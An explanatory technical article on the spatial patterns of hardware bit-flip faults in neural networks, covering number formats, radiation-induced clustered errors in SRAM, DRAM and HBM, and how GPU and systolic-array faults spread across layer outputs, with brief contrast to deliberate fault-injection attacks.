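# Local and Dispersed Hardware Faults in Neural Networks: How Accidental Errors and Deliberate Attacks Differ in Spatial Pattern

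## What a hardware fault is and how its location is described

A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Computers store these numbers as 0s and 1s in memory cells. Occasionally a hardware error turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0, which engineers call a bit flip. If the cause is a passing disturbance that leaves the hardware undamaged, such as a particle striking the chip, the wrong value is a soft error. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introductory survey of fault injection (deliberately causing or simulating faults to test or attack a system), dates the first report of such errors to 1975, when researchers described four upsets in 17 years of satellite operation.

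Accidental and deliberate bit flips seem likely to follow different spatial patterns. A particle disturbs one small region of a chip, so if it flips several cells, those cells are usually neighbours. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip has no reason to keep them together. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes such an attack as a choice of k distinct bit positions among all the bits that hold the network's parameters, with k kept small for stealth and practicality. This definition does not restrict the distance between the bits, so they could be side by side or spread from the first layer to the last. Whether the two patterns really differ, and whether the difference matters for the damage, depends on what "together" means, which can be several things in a neural network.

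### How a network stores its numbers

The simplest format in common use is INT8, an eight-bit integer. Its top bit counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the number 3 is 00000011. Flipping the lowest bit changes 3 to 2. Flipping the top bit instead gives 10000011, which is −128 + 2 + 1, or −125. A network that uses INT8 multiplies each integer by a scale factor to recover the real weight, so with a scale of 0.01 the second flip turns 0.03 into −1.25. This error is large but bounded, because −1.25 is still a value that a weight with the same scale could have without a fault.

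Floating-point formats offer much less protection of this kind. They divide their bits into a sign, an exponent that sets the power of two, and a mantissa that fills in the detail. Float16 has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, and an ordinary float16 number has the value

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where s is the sign bit, and e and m are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers. Take the weight 0.0625, which is 2^−4. Here e is 11 (01011 in binary) and m is 0. The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it makes e equal to 27, and the weight becomes 2^12, or 4,096. It is now 65,536 times too large. Other single flips in the same weight do far less:

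| Bit flipped (counting from 0 at the low end) | Part of the number | 0.0625 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.06256 |
| 9 | highest mantissa bit | 0.09375 |
| 13 | second-highest exponent bit (1 to 0) | 0.00024 |
| 14 | highest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 4,096 |
| 15 | sign | −0.0625 |

The two flips in neighbouring exponent bits change the weight in opposite directions because one bit was a 1 and the other a 0. Flipping the 1 to 0 shrinks the weight to almost nothing, which effectively removes one term among thousands from the sum. Flipping the 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so its term can outweigh all the others. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), an early study of single flips in small image classifiers, found the same asymmetry in the 32-bit format FP32. Severe damage came only from 0-to-1 flips in exponent bits, above all the highest one.

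Trained weights are vulnerable to this because they lie close to zero, and in these formats values close to zero have a 0 in their highest exponent bit, which a fault can flip to 1. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier with FP32 weights, by flipping one randomly chosen sign or exponent bit at a time. The network then misclassified about 1.8% of the images it had previously classified correctly, and the highest exponent bit accounted for 99.8% of those errors.

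Language models behave similarly, at least when the flips occur in values that the model computes. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in the float16 calculations of Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Flipping bit 14 reduced its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84.00% to 62.79%. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, tested one bit position at a time, from lower to higher, flipping that bit in 1% of the float16 values they targeted in Llama-3 8B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 6.64 without faults. It rose to 7.01 with flips in bit 11, which change a value by a factor of 4, and to 98.6 with flips in bit 12, which change it by a factor of 16.

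### Stored weights and computed values

A flip in a stored weight lasts until the correct value overwrites it, and the network uses the wrong weight for every input until then. It is still a soft error because reloading the weight fixes it, whereas a cell physically stuck at 0 or 1 would be wrong again after a reload. A flip in a computed value (an activation) normally lasts only until the next calculation overwrites it.

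Any test of faults therefore needs a fault model, a stated assumption about what a fault changes, where, how often and for how long. Geissler and colleagues kept each weight fault in place while 1,000 images went through the network, but drew a new activation fault for every image. Huang and colleagues compared weight and activation faults in language models, with one flip per trial. Their three models averaged 42.43% without faults on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A flip in an activation while the model read the prompt lowered the average to 40.18%, and a flip in a weight at the same stage lowered it to 38.23%. They attribute the gap to duration, because the wrong weight continues to disturb every later step of a long answer.

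The distinction between temporary and lasting faults is not always clear. A language model saves some of its intermediate results for the prompt in a store called the KV cache and reads them again for each new word it writes. A momentary computing error can leave a wrong value in that cache, and the value stays there for the rest of the answer.

### Four ways of being close together

The most literal way to describe a fault's location is by its physical position on the chip, with distance measured from cell to cell. A single-event upset (SEU) is a change of state that one particle causes in one cell. If one particle flips several cells, the event is a multiple-cell upset (MCU). Under the definition on SPENVIS, a European online system for modelling the space environment, the cells need not belong to the same memory word.

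The second space is the memory word, a fixed group of bits, often 64, that the hardware handles as a unit. Several wrong bits in one word from one event are called a multi-bit upset (MBU), but papers use the term inconsistently. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023), a radiation test of programmable chips, counts an MBU within a "configuration frame", a block of the bits that set up the chip's logic. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) uses MBU for a physical cluster that may be spread over several words.

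Words matter because error correction works on one word at a time. The standard code is SECDED (single error correction, double error detection). In the usual arrangement, which Mubarik and colleagues describe, it adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits. When the hardware reads the word, it uses the check bits to correct one wrong bit or to detect, but not correct, two. The code isn't guaranteed to correct or even detect three or more wrong bits.

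Designers protect words against clusters by interleaving, placing the bits of each word apart on the chip so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. A particle that flips a few adjacent cells then leaves only one wrong bit in each affected word, which SECDED can correct. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* notes that this works best when the cluster is no larger than the interleaving scheme.

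The third space is the weight tensor, the array that holds one layer's weights, where entries are close if their rows and columns are nearby. The parameter layout maps these weights to storage cells and depends on both software and hardware. The fourth and last space is the layer's output, where a fault is described by how many computed values are wrong and whether they are next to one another.

A worked example shows how little closeness in one space guarantees in another. Suppose that a burst flips eight adjacent cells in a memory that holds float16 weights, four to each 64-bit word. The weights form a square matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, stored row by row. Each output of the layer is the sum of one row's weights multiplied by the inputs:

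y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_i,1024 x_1024

If the memory is not interleaved and the burst stays inside one word, all eight flips land in one weight or in two adjacent weights in the same row, so one output is wrong for each input. The fault is therefore compact in memory, in the weight matrix and in the output.

Now suppose the memory is interleaved so that eight neighbouring cells belong to eight different words, and that consecutive words go in turn to 32 separate banks. The next word in the same bank is then 32 words, or 128 weights, further on. The burst is still eight cells wide on the chip, but it flips only one bit in each of eight words. SECDED would correct all eight flips, but Geissler and colleagues point out that designers often reserve such codes for selected critical blocks because of their overhead. Without a code, the flips might strike entries 5, 133, 261 and so on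 up to 901 of a single row, about as scattered as eight entries of one row can be. They also strike the same bit position in all eight weights, so they are likely to be either all harmless or all ruinous.

The eight scattered weight errors make only one output value wrong, because all eight weights belong to the same row and feed the same sum. If the same particle had hit the same chip but the software had stored the matrix column by column, those eight cells would have held weights from eight different rows, and eight outputs, spaced 128 places apart, would have been wrong.

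Other kinds of layer spread a fault differently. A convolutional layer, common in image classifiers, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so one wrong weight can distort a whole grid of outputs. Geissler and colleagues give an example in which a large wrong value in one filter of the first layer of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, distorted the outputs of later layers and made the network read a 0 as a 7. Even in the matrix example, the single wrong output becomes an input to the next layer, where it can affect every value, so a description of how far a fault spreads should specify which layer's output was examined.

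### How many, how far apart, and whether anyone chose

The number of flips is the easiest property to state, and studies give it as either a count or a bit error rate. The bit error rate is the probability that any given bit is wrong, and studies usually apply it to each bit independently. Whatever their number, faults are clustered if they are close together in a given space (the chip, a word or a tensor) and scattered if they are far apart in that same space. Faults in either pattern are chosen if someone selected their positions for the damage they do.

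The bit flips in an attack are not always few, far apart and deliberately chosen, though talk of "attacks" and "accidents" tends to treat these three properties as going together. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes a defence against malicious flips, and its threat model includes isolated single-bit errors, clusters within one codeword (a word plus its check bits) and bursts over adjacent locations. The paper acknowledges that ordinary hardware faults can also cause such errors.

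Physical limits also restrict which bits an attacker can flip. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a laser can flip a single bit, while a drop in supply voltage affects the entire chip. Electromagnetic fault injection (EMFI), which uses a short pulse from a probe held near the chip, has a local effect but cannot target a single bit. Rowhammer flips bits in a memory row by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, and it works only on data stored in vulnerable cells. An attacker may therefore want to flip eight widely separated bits but have a tool that affects a group of neighboring bits.

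A fault can also hit a highly damaging location by chance. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the INT8 weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of 3 in 10,000. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed near normal, but in 26 it passed 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. Because the model has millions of weights, that rate flips almost the same number of bits in every trial, so the number of flips can hardly explain the difference. The trials differed in which bits were flipped, and the same work identified single bits that could reproduce the collapse by themselves.

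This makes careless comparisons easy. An experiment might find that eight chosen flips in distant layers do more harm than eight random flips in one memory word. The two sets have the same number of flips, but they differ in spacing and in how the flips were selected. They probably differ in bit significance as well, because a 64-bit word of float16 weights contains only four highest exponent bits, whereas a search through the whole network can place all eight flips in such bits. The difference in harm would be real, but the experiment would not show that distance caused it.

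## Why accidental memory errors cluster, as radiation tests show

Many soft errors at ground level begin with cosmic rays, atomic nuclei from space that hit the atmosphere and produce a shower of neutrons. *Scaling Effects on Neutron-Induced Soft Error in SRAMs Down to 22nm Process* (Ibe, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2009) estimates that about 20 neutrons with energies above 1 MeV (a million electronvolts) cross each square centimetre of Tokyo every hour.

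Neutrons have no electric charge, so nearly all of them pass through a chip without disturbing anything. Occasionally, one hits the nucleus of a silicon atom and breaks it apart. The fragments, such as a magnesium nucleus or an alpha particle, are charged and knock electrons loose along their path, leaving trails of free electrons and holes, the gaps that behave like positive charges. Ions from an accelerator and alpha particles from slightly radioactive packaging leave such trails directly.

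Most of the memory on a processor chip is SRAM (static random-access memory), in which each cell uses a small loop of transistors to hold one bit as a high or low voltage. Electric fields pull in charge released close to a transistor, and more diffuses in. If the collected charge exceeds the cell's critical charge, the loop switches state and the bit flips.

The trail often contains far more charge than that. A particle's linear energy transfer (LET) is the energy it deposits per unit of path. In silicon, an LET of 1 MeV·cm²/mg frees about 10 femtocoulombs (fC) per micrometre. *Impact of Locations of Circuit Components on Multiple Cell Upset Mitigation* (Mandai, Nakajima and colleagues, 2026) reports calculated critical charges of 1.2 to 3.8 fC for the flip-flops (one-bit stores inside logic circuits) of a 22 nm test chip. The alpha particles used in the study, with an LET of 0.645, would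 free about 7 fC per micrometre, and the weaker of its two xenon beams, with an LET of 33.1, would free about 340.

### How one strike reaches several cells

The simplest way for a strike to flip several cells is charge sharing, in which charge spreads out from the strike's trail and every transistor it reaches collects some. In the standard layout on Mandai and colleagues' chip, the closest pairs of vulnerable transistors were only 0.19 micrometres apart, so charge from one strike could easily reach both transistors in a pair.

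The parasitic bipolar effect can spread the disturbance further. Transistors of the same type sit together in a well, a region of silicon connected to the power supply or ground by contacts called taps. Charge from a strike shifts the well's voltage. If the shift is large enough, parts of an ordinary transistor act as a second, unintended bipolar transistor and feed extra current into the cell. This can happen to any cell in the disturbed stretch of the well, including cells that collected too little charge to flip otherwise. Clusters in SRAM therefore tend to be longer along a well than across wells.

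Mandai and colleagues separated charge sharing from the bipolar effect using flip-flops that keep three copies of each bit and output the majority value. A wrong output means that at least two copies flipped. One layout had no special protection, a second moved the vulnerable parts of the copies further apart, and a third combined wider spacing with extra taps. The second layout had fewer errors than the first, and they attributed this drop to charge sharing. They attributed the further drop in the third layout to the bipolar effect. Under the weaker xenon beam, charge sharing accounted for 62% of errors and the bipolar effect for 26%. Under the stronger beam, with an LET of 42.5, the figures were 54% and 31%.

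The subtraction is approximate because the third layout also placed some vulnerable transistors closer together than the second did, which probably makes the bipolar share look too small. With alpha particles, by contrast, extra spacing reduced errors by only 15% and extra taps brought no further benefit. Errors were also very rare, so the ordinary spacing already seems to have been enough for such weak particles.

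### Cluster sizes in SRAM and flip-flops

Engineers name each manufacturing generation by a length, such as 130 nm or 22 nm, and a smaller number means denser cells. The charge cloud does not shrink in step with the cells, so more of them fall inside it. Ibe and colleagues simulated the consequences for SRAM by following the fragments of each nuclear reaction through a model of the cell array:

| Generation | Share of events that flip several cells | Most cells flipped in one event | Error rate per megabit (130 nm = 1) |
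|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 7% | 10 | 1 |
| 90 nm | 14.8% | 16 | 1.00 |
| 65 nm | 21.2% | 19 | 0.81 |
| 45 nm | 27.2% | 48 | 0.55 |
| 32 nm | 38.5% | 52 | 0.38 |
| 22 nm | 46% | 175 | 0.22 |

All the figures in the table are predictions. The model assumed that cell area and critical charge halve with each generation while the operating voltage and the depth of the structures stay fixed. Its developers warned that a lower voltage would raise the error rate and that shallower structures would reduce it. *Impact of Scaling on Neutron-Induced Soft Error in SRAMs* (Ibe, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2010), a fuller account, reports that the simulator's results were within 20% of experimental error data. That comparison used memories from the 180 to 130 nm generations, so the 46% figure is an extrapolation far beyond the tested range.

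The rate of multi-cell events rises less steeply than their share, because much of the rise in the share comes from the decline of single-cell events. If the error rate in the last column counts events, as the shares do, multiplying it by the share gives the rate of multi-cell events per megabit. That rate peaks at 65 nm, at about 2.5 times its 130 nm value, and falls to about 1.4 times that value by 22 nm.

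Measurements on later chips agree with the direction of the prediction but do not test its numbers. In *Multi-Cell Soft Errors at Advanced Technology Nodes*, Bhuva, Tam and colleagues (2015) fired heavy ions at two SRAMs, one with flat (planar) 28 nm transistors and the other with 16 nm FinFETs, whose channels are thin fins standing up from the surface. In the 16 nm memory, multi-cell events outnumbered single-cell ones, which the team attributes to the memory's small cells. But heavy ions are mainly a hazard in space and usually leave denser trails than the fragments from a neutron collision, so the multi-cell share at ground level could be much lower.

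For neutrons, Kumar, Cho and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Neutron-Induced Multibit-Upset Clusters in a 14-nm Flip-Flop Array*, found that small clusters with a short span contributed most to the rate of multi-cell errors and that large ones contributed less. The clusters also followed the distances between circuit nodes closely. (They call any such cluster a multi-bit upset, whether or not its bits share a word.)

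The shape of memory cells, as well as their density, affects how errors cluster. The standard SRAM cell changed drastically between the 90 nm and 65 nm generations, which greatly affected the distribution of clusters, according to Clemente Barreira, Hubert and colleagues (2021) in *Impact of the Bitcell Topology on the Multiple Cell Upsets*. They used proton and neutron measurements for 130 nm to 65 nm memories and simulations for 45 nm to 14 nm. A cluster size measured in one generation therefore does not reliably predict cluster size in the next, even for the same particle.

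### DRAM and stacked GPU memory

The weights of a large model are usually held in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. Many graphics processors (GPUs) that run these models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips beside the processor.

In *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021) exposed a GPU with second-generation high-bandwidth memory (HBM2) to a neutron beam. About 74% of the soft errors affected a single bit of the data delivered in one memory access. Another 23% affected several bits of one byte, and about 2% were larger errors that spread over several steps of the transfer. The team attributed the locality of the multi-bit errors to the structure of the memory. A byte is half of a float16 weight, so if the software stores each weight in consecutive bytes, most of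 the multi-bit errors would have stayed inside one weight.

DRAM errors can also cluster without charge sharing, because many cells depend on the same supporting circuit. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such circuit, the sub-wordline driver, which activates a short stretch of a row and can corrupt all the cells it serves if it fails. In DDR5, a common type of main memory, each access takes 8 bits from each of several small tiles of cells, and two neighbouring tiles share a driver. One defective driver can therefore produce up to 16 wrong bits in one access, and most DDR5 errors stay within this limit. In HBM3, a driver typically serves 32 data bits per access, which is more than the memory's internal error correction can repair (*RangeGuard*, 2026). If those bits are consecutive in the stored data, they cover only two float16 weights.

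A worn-out driver causes permanent or intermittent faults rather than soft errors. Kim and colleagues say that such faults increasingly overshadow soft errors in DRAM as cells shrink. They add that column faults typically flip one bit per access, while row faults can flip several and so are harder for error correction to handle.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, examined over two years of error logs from more than 60,000 HBM2 chips in working data centres. Of the 1,430 banks (grids of memory cells in rows and columns) that had errors, 50.0% had them in just one cell, 29.2% mainly along one or two columns, 4.97% mainly along rows, and 11.1% in an irregular pattern. In ordinary DRAM, by contrast, row errors are more common than column errors. The team suspects that failures in the vertical wires through the HBM stack explain the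 difference.

These percentages and the beam results measure different things. A beam test records separate events, most of them soft errors, whereas the logs combine all the errors in a bank over two years, so two errors in one column may have occurred months apart. A failed column also affects a network differently from a burst inside one byte. Each access may contain only one wrong bit, which SECDED can correct, but without correction the errors recur in row after row and may affect weights that are far apart in the model.

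### Accidents that are large or scattered

Some particle strikes do far more than flip a few neighbouring cells. Tsiligiannis, Dilillo and colleagues (2013), in *Multiple-Cell-Upsets on a commercial 90nm SRAM in Dynamic Mode*, tested a 32-megabit memory under neutrons of 10 to 800 MeV. In static mode, where the memory simply held its data between readings, they saw only the usual small clusters. When they read and wrote continuously, three much larger kinds appeared:

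- Blocks of about 100 to 700 wrong cells, usually within an area of 16 by 128 cells.
- Horizontal bands of roughly 30,000 to 50,000 wrong cells across half or all of the memory's width.
- Vertical blocks of 20,000 to 90,000 wrong cells at the left or right edge.

The team suspects that the first and third kinds come from micro-latchup, a brief short circuit through parasitic transistors. The memory's design confines this short circuit to one region. The regular bands instead suggest a fault in the addressing or readout circuits. The smallest of these blocks were common, with about two for every three ordinary clusters in one test at 50°C. There was only about one vertical block for every forty ordinary clusters, but each flipped so many cells that vertical blocks probably account for most of the wrong bits in that test.

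Interleaving offers little protection against events this large. Designers typically leave 8 to 16 cells between consecutive bits of a word, according to Tsiligiannis and colleagues. Even the smaller blocks, however, were usually 128 cells wide and often caused more than two wrong bits in the same word.

A single nuclear reaction might also flip a few cells that are very far apart, because its fragments fly off in different directions. In the simulation by Ibe and colleagues, no event at 32 nm flipped more than 52 cells, but the flips from the most spread-out event spanned a rectangle of about 1.9 million cells. This is an extreme case from a model, but it shows that the errors caused by one particle are not always confined to a small area.

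Separate particle strikes produce a scattered pattern of errors as they accumulate. *Trikarenos* (2024) describes a 28 nm processor chip with 2,555,904 bits of memory in a neutron beam. The memory had a median of 492 errors per hour and 18,786 errors in total. A scrubber, a circuit that regularly reads the memory and repairs what it can, found only single errors and corrected all of them. Some particles may still have flipped several cells, because interleaving can make a cluster look like several single errors.

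How much damage accumulates depends on the time between repairs. The number of bits in this memory equals 65,536 words of 39 bits, the usual size of a 32-bit word with its SECDED check bits. If n independent flips land at random among N words, the expected number of pairs in the same word is about

n² / 2N

With an hour between repairs, n is 492 and the expected number of pairs is about 1.8, each of which would prevent the correction of one word. With a minute between repairs, n is about 8.2, and the expected number over the whole hour falls to 0.03. The remaining flips are spread randomly over the memory, so a system without error correction would gradually accumulate scattered wrong weights even though each particle acted locally.

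The same reasoning helps rule out coincidence as the source of the clusters in radiation tests. Suppose a test reads this memory every five minutes and counts two flips within three cells of each other, in either direction, as one event. About 41 separate strikes would occur between readings, and unrelated flips would land that close together only about once per 2,600 flips. That is too rare to account for the shares of multi-cell events in the tests above.

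Low voltage can cause errors even without a particle strike. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between transistors, so some SRAM cells need a higher voltage than others to hold or deliver their bit reliably. When a designer lowers the supply voltage to save energy, the weakest cells fail first, and more fail as the voltage drops further. Their positions look largely random and vary from chip to chip, but on any one chip mostly the same cells fail each time, so researchers can train networks to tolerate them. The cells in a column also share wires and a sense amplifier, the circuit that reads their weak signals, so a weak amplifier can cause errors down the whole column. Low voltage also reduces the critical charge, so a particle that would flip one cell at full voltage may flip several.

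Other regular patterns have less certain causes. In their HBM2 logs, Wu and colleagues found far more errors in every eighth column of a bank (7, 15, 23 and 31) than in the others, a pattern that is neither compact nor random. They suspect crosstalk, which is unwanted interference between neighbouring signals.

### What a beam test cannot show directly

A beam delivers neutrons much faster than nature does, so its raw error counts say nothing about ordinary conditions until someone converts them. The usual unit is the FIT, one failure per billion hours. Gupta, Lo and Callegari (2024), in *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam*, describe the conversion that NVIDIA uses:

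FIT per megabit = (events ÷ neutrons per cm²) × 13 × 10⁹ ÷ megabits tested

Here 13 is the number of neutrons per square centimetre per hour in New York City. The *Trikarenos* test recorded 18,786 errors after 6.88 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, which gives about 139 FIT per megabit. The tested memory would have one error roughly every 320 years in New York, compared with 492 per hour in the beam. A gigabyte of the same cells would have about ten errors a year in New York.

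The acceleration varies by facility and has to be included in the calculation. Gupta and colleagues give a factor of a billion for their beam, while *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) gives a range of 4 to 7 orders of magnitude for the beams used in its GPU tests. The conversion is not always reliable. When the NVIDIA team reduced the flux to a tenth, the failure rates were much higher than expected, and the team lists this as an open issue in its slides. The team's formula also counts events regardless of how many bits flip, so cluster size can't be determined from a FIT rate alone.

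An intense beam can also damage the chip being tested. Sullivan and colleagues found intermittent errors in their GPU memory that came from cells the beam had damaged. They had to filter these out before describing the soft errors, because repeated failures of the damaged cells would have distorted the pattern. The test mode also affects the observed pattern, since the 90 nm memory showed none of its large blocks in static mode.

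The physical position of the errors is often the hardest thing to recover from a commercial chip, because tests record logical addresses and manufacturers rarely publish how these correspond to rows, columns and wells. Tsiligiannis and colleagues had to infer the spacing of the well taps in their memory from the shapes of the error blocks.

Modern DRAM corrects some errors inside the chip, which makes their spatial distribution harder to study. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) explains that researchers first have to reconstruct the errors as they were before correction, including those in hidden check bits. The internal correction can also add errors. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that a code designed for one wrong bit turns about 45% of double-bit errors into triple-bit errors by flipping a bit that was right. DDR5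 requires any such mistake to stay within a small region, typically 16 bits, so part of the clustering visible from outside a DDR5 chip may come from this rule rather than from the original fault.

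## How one fault in a computing unit corrupts many values

A particle strike disturbs as small an area in a computing circuit as it does in memory. But processors save time and energy by fetching a number once and using it many times, and by using one control circuit to direct many calculations. An error in a shared number or circuit affects every result that depends on it, so a fault in one small area can leave wrong values across a large part of a layer's output.

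### A small worked example

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. Let each row of a matrix A hold one input, such as one word of a text or one patch of an image, and let each column of a matrix W hold the weights for one output feature. The entries of the product Y = AW are

y_ij = a_i1 w_1j + a_i2 w_2j + …

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4), and W has the rows (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 2). The table shows Y without a fault and with each of four faults. Wrong values are in bold.

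| Fault | Row 1 of Y | Row 2 of Y | Row 3 of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 5 | 7, 3, 5 | 8, 12, 10 |
| The product 3 × 2 comes out as 14 | 4, 6, 5 | **15**, 3, 5 | 8, 12, 10 |
| The weight w_11 changes from 2 to 10 | **12**, 6, 5 | **31**, 3, 5 | **24**, 12, 10 |
| The input value a_21 changes from 3 to 11 | 4, 6, 5 | **23**, 3, **13** | 8, 12, 10 |
| The unit that computes the top-left block never writes its results | **0**, **0**, 5 | **0**, **0**, 5 | 8, 12, 10 |

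The first three faults all flip the bit worth 8. The wrong product enters one sum, so one output is wrong. The processor holds the wrong weight and reuses it for every input, so the whole first column of Y is wrong, by 8 times the input value in each row. The wrong input value is multiplied by every weight in its row of W, which would corrupt the whole second row of Y, but the middle weight is 0, so the middle output is still correct. In the last case, a control fault stops one unit from writing without flipping any bits, and the unit's block of the output still contains the zeros that were there before.

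In a layer that processes 1,024 rows of input, the same weight fault could change 1,024 outputs. If the flip came halfway through, it would change only about half of them. The fault would disappear when the processor next loaded that weight from memory.

### Systolic arrays

Some AI chips, including Google's TPU, multiply matrices with a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which each unit keeps one weight in a register, a small store inside the processor. Input values enter from the left and move along the rows. Running sums move down, so each column of the grid produces one column of the output matrix Y. When the matrix is larger than the grid, an accumulator below each column adds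 up the partial sums. Later stages round the total to 8 bits and apply a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

The effect of a flip depends on which of these registers it hits. A wrong weight affects one column of outputs for as long as it stays in place. A wrong input value moves right and enters the sum of every column it has yet to cross. A wrong running sum affects one output.

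*Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2024) tested the registers of a systolic array in a simulation that follows every register from one clock cycle to the next. The simulated grids had 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 units and processed random numbers that resembled a network's weights and inputs. Each of 10 million runs flipped one bit in a random register at a random moment. Faults in the registers that carry input values became more likely to reach the output as the grid grew. The paper attributes this to the wrong value reaching more columns, which made it more likely that at least one result was positive and survived the ReLU.

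Flips in the 8-bit weight and input registers reached more outputs but mostly caused small errors. Larger output errors came from flips in the 32-bit registers that hold running sums.

The 2025 simulations used three small image classifiers instead of random numbers. In a network with three fully connected layers that reads handwritten digits, up to about 25% of faults in the accumulators changed the answer, while faults in the 8-bit registers had little effect. The highest rate was about 2.5% in LeNet, a convolutional network, on the same digits, and 30% in a LeNet that classifies small colour photographs. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the higher rate on photographs mainly to that network's lower accuracy (70.8%, compared with 98.6% on digits), because a less certain network has less margin for error.

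These results probably understate how many outputs a wrong weight can corrupt in a fully connected layer. The simulator processed one image at a time, so each weight in such a layer contributed to only one output, as in a matrix A with a single row. A server that processes many inputs together would reuse the wrong weight for all of them.

### GPUs in a neutron beam

A GPU divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns them to its streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM runs threads (parallel streams of instructions) in groups of 32 called warps. The threads in a warp execute the same instruction together and share a scheduler.

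In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues placed two NVIDIA GPUs, a K40 and a V100, in neutron beams in Britain and the United States. The GPUs multiplied matrices (2,048 × 2,048 on the K40 and 16,384 × 16,384 on the V100) or ran neural networks that process images. The team kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs, so several wrong values in one run almost certainly came from a single neutron.

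Most of the corrupted matrices contained more than one wrong value. The team sorted the corrupted matrices into four patterns: a single value, a line along one row or column, a "square" of four or more values spread over a rectangle, and a random scatter. The team attributes the squares to scheduling faults. If a thread goes to the wrong streaming multiprocessor, or some threads fail to wait for the others, the whole tile is likely to be wrong.

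Error correction protects registers and caches, where faults cause mostly single-value and line errors, but it does not protect the scheduler. With error correction on, the remaining errors in FP32 multiplication were mainly square and single-value errors. The team considers square errors potentially the most harmful pattern for neural networks.

The network results support the same conclusion, though their exact size is doubtful. On the K40, 8% of the silent errors (wrong outputs without a crash or warning) in the object detector YOLOv1 changed what it detected when error correction was off, and 61% did when it was on. Error correction also reportedly reduced the total rate of silent errors in YOLOv1 by 21%. Together, these figures would mean that errors that changed detections were about six times as frequent with error correction on, which is hard to explain.

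Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tried to reproduce the beam errors in software with NVBitFI, a tool that alters the results of instructions while a program runs on a real GPU. Flipping one bit in the result of one instruction always left one wrong value in the output matrix, so this common form of injection never produced the lines and squares seen in the beam experiments. The team therefore added three other fault models: a random value in one result, random values in a whole warp, and zeros in a whole warp. In matrix multiplication without tensor cores (the GPU's dedicated matrix circuits), squares made up 95% of the errors from whole-warp injections in FP32 and 99% in FP16.

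In the newer detector YOLOv3, a mix of all four fault models caused 8.66 times as many harmful errors as single bit flips alone in FP32, and 3.53 times as many in FP16. The mix also came close to the error rate measured in the beam. This is good evidence that single flips are too mild a model of faults in a GPU's computing circuits. The match with the beam is weaker evidence for this mix, because the whole-warp models came from earlier register-level simulations, each fault model received the same number of injections regardless of how often such faults really occur, and the test images had already produced harmful errors in the beam.

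The harm a fault does depends on the corrupted values as well as the shape of the pattern. Zeros in a whole warp changed YOLOv3's output in 4.0% of FP32 injections, compared with 25.7% for the four fault models combined. Random values in a whole warp were the most harmful of the four.

### The shapes of corrupted outputs

The output of a convolutional layer is a stack of grids called channels, so its errors can form patterns in three dimensions. Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors*, catalogued these patterns for individual operations from YOLOv3 on an older NVIDIA GPU. They flipped single bits in the registers and other storage that a thread used, but left out main memory and caches on the assumption that error correction protects them. Their 360,000 injections produced 137,004 corrupted outputs. For three convolutional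 layers, the shapes had these frequencies:

| Shape | Which values are wrong | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single point | one value | 42.7% | 40.9% | 50.5% |
| Same row | several values in one row of one channel | 18.7% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Bullet wake | the same position in several channels | 20.6% | 32.9% | 25.4% |
| Shattered glass | one or more bullet wakes, plus part or all of a row in at least one channel | 16.2% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
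| Random | no regular pattern | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Half or more of the corrupted outputs therefore had several wrong values, although each came from one flipped bit. Simpler operations, such as addition and ReLU, gave a single wrong value in 84.5% to 91.9% of cases. In those operations each thread computes one value by itself, whereas threads in a convolution exchange data through shared memory.

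A bullet wake also shows how much the description of a pattern depends on how the parameters or computed values are laid out in memory. The first layer's output has 256 channels of 13 × 13 values. If the software stores one channel after another, values at the same position in consecutive channels are 169 values apart. If it stores all the channels of each position together, they are neighbours.

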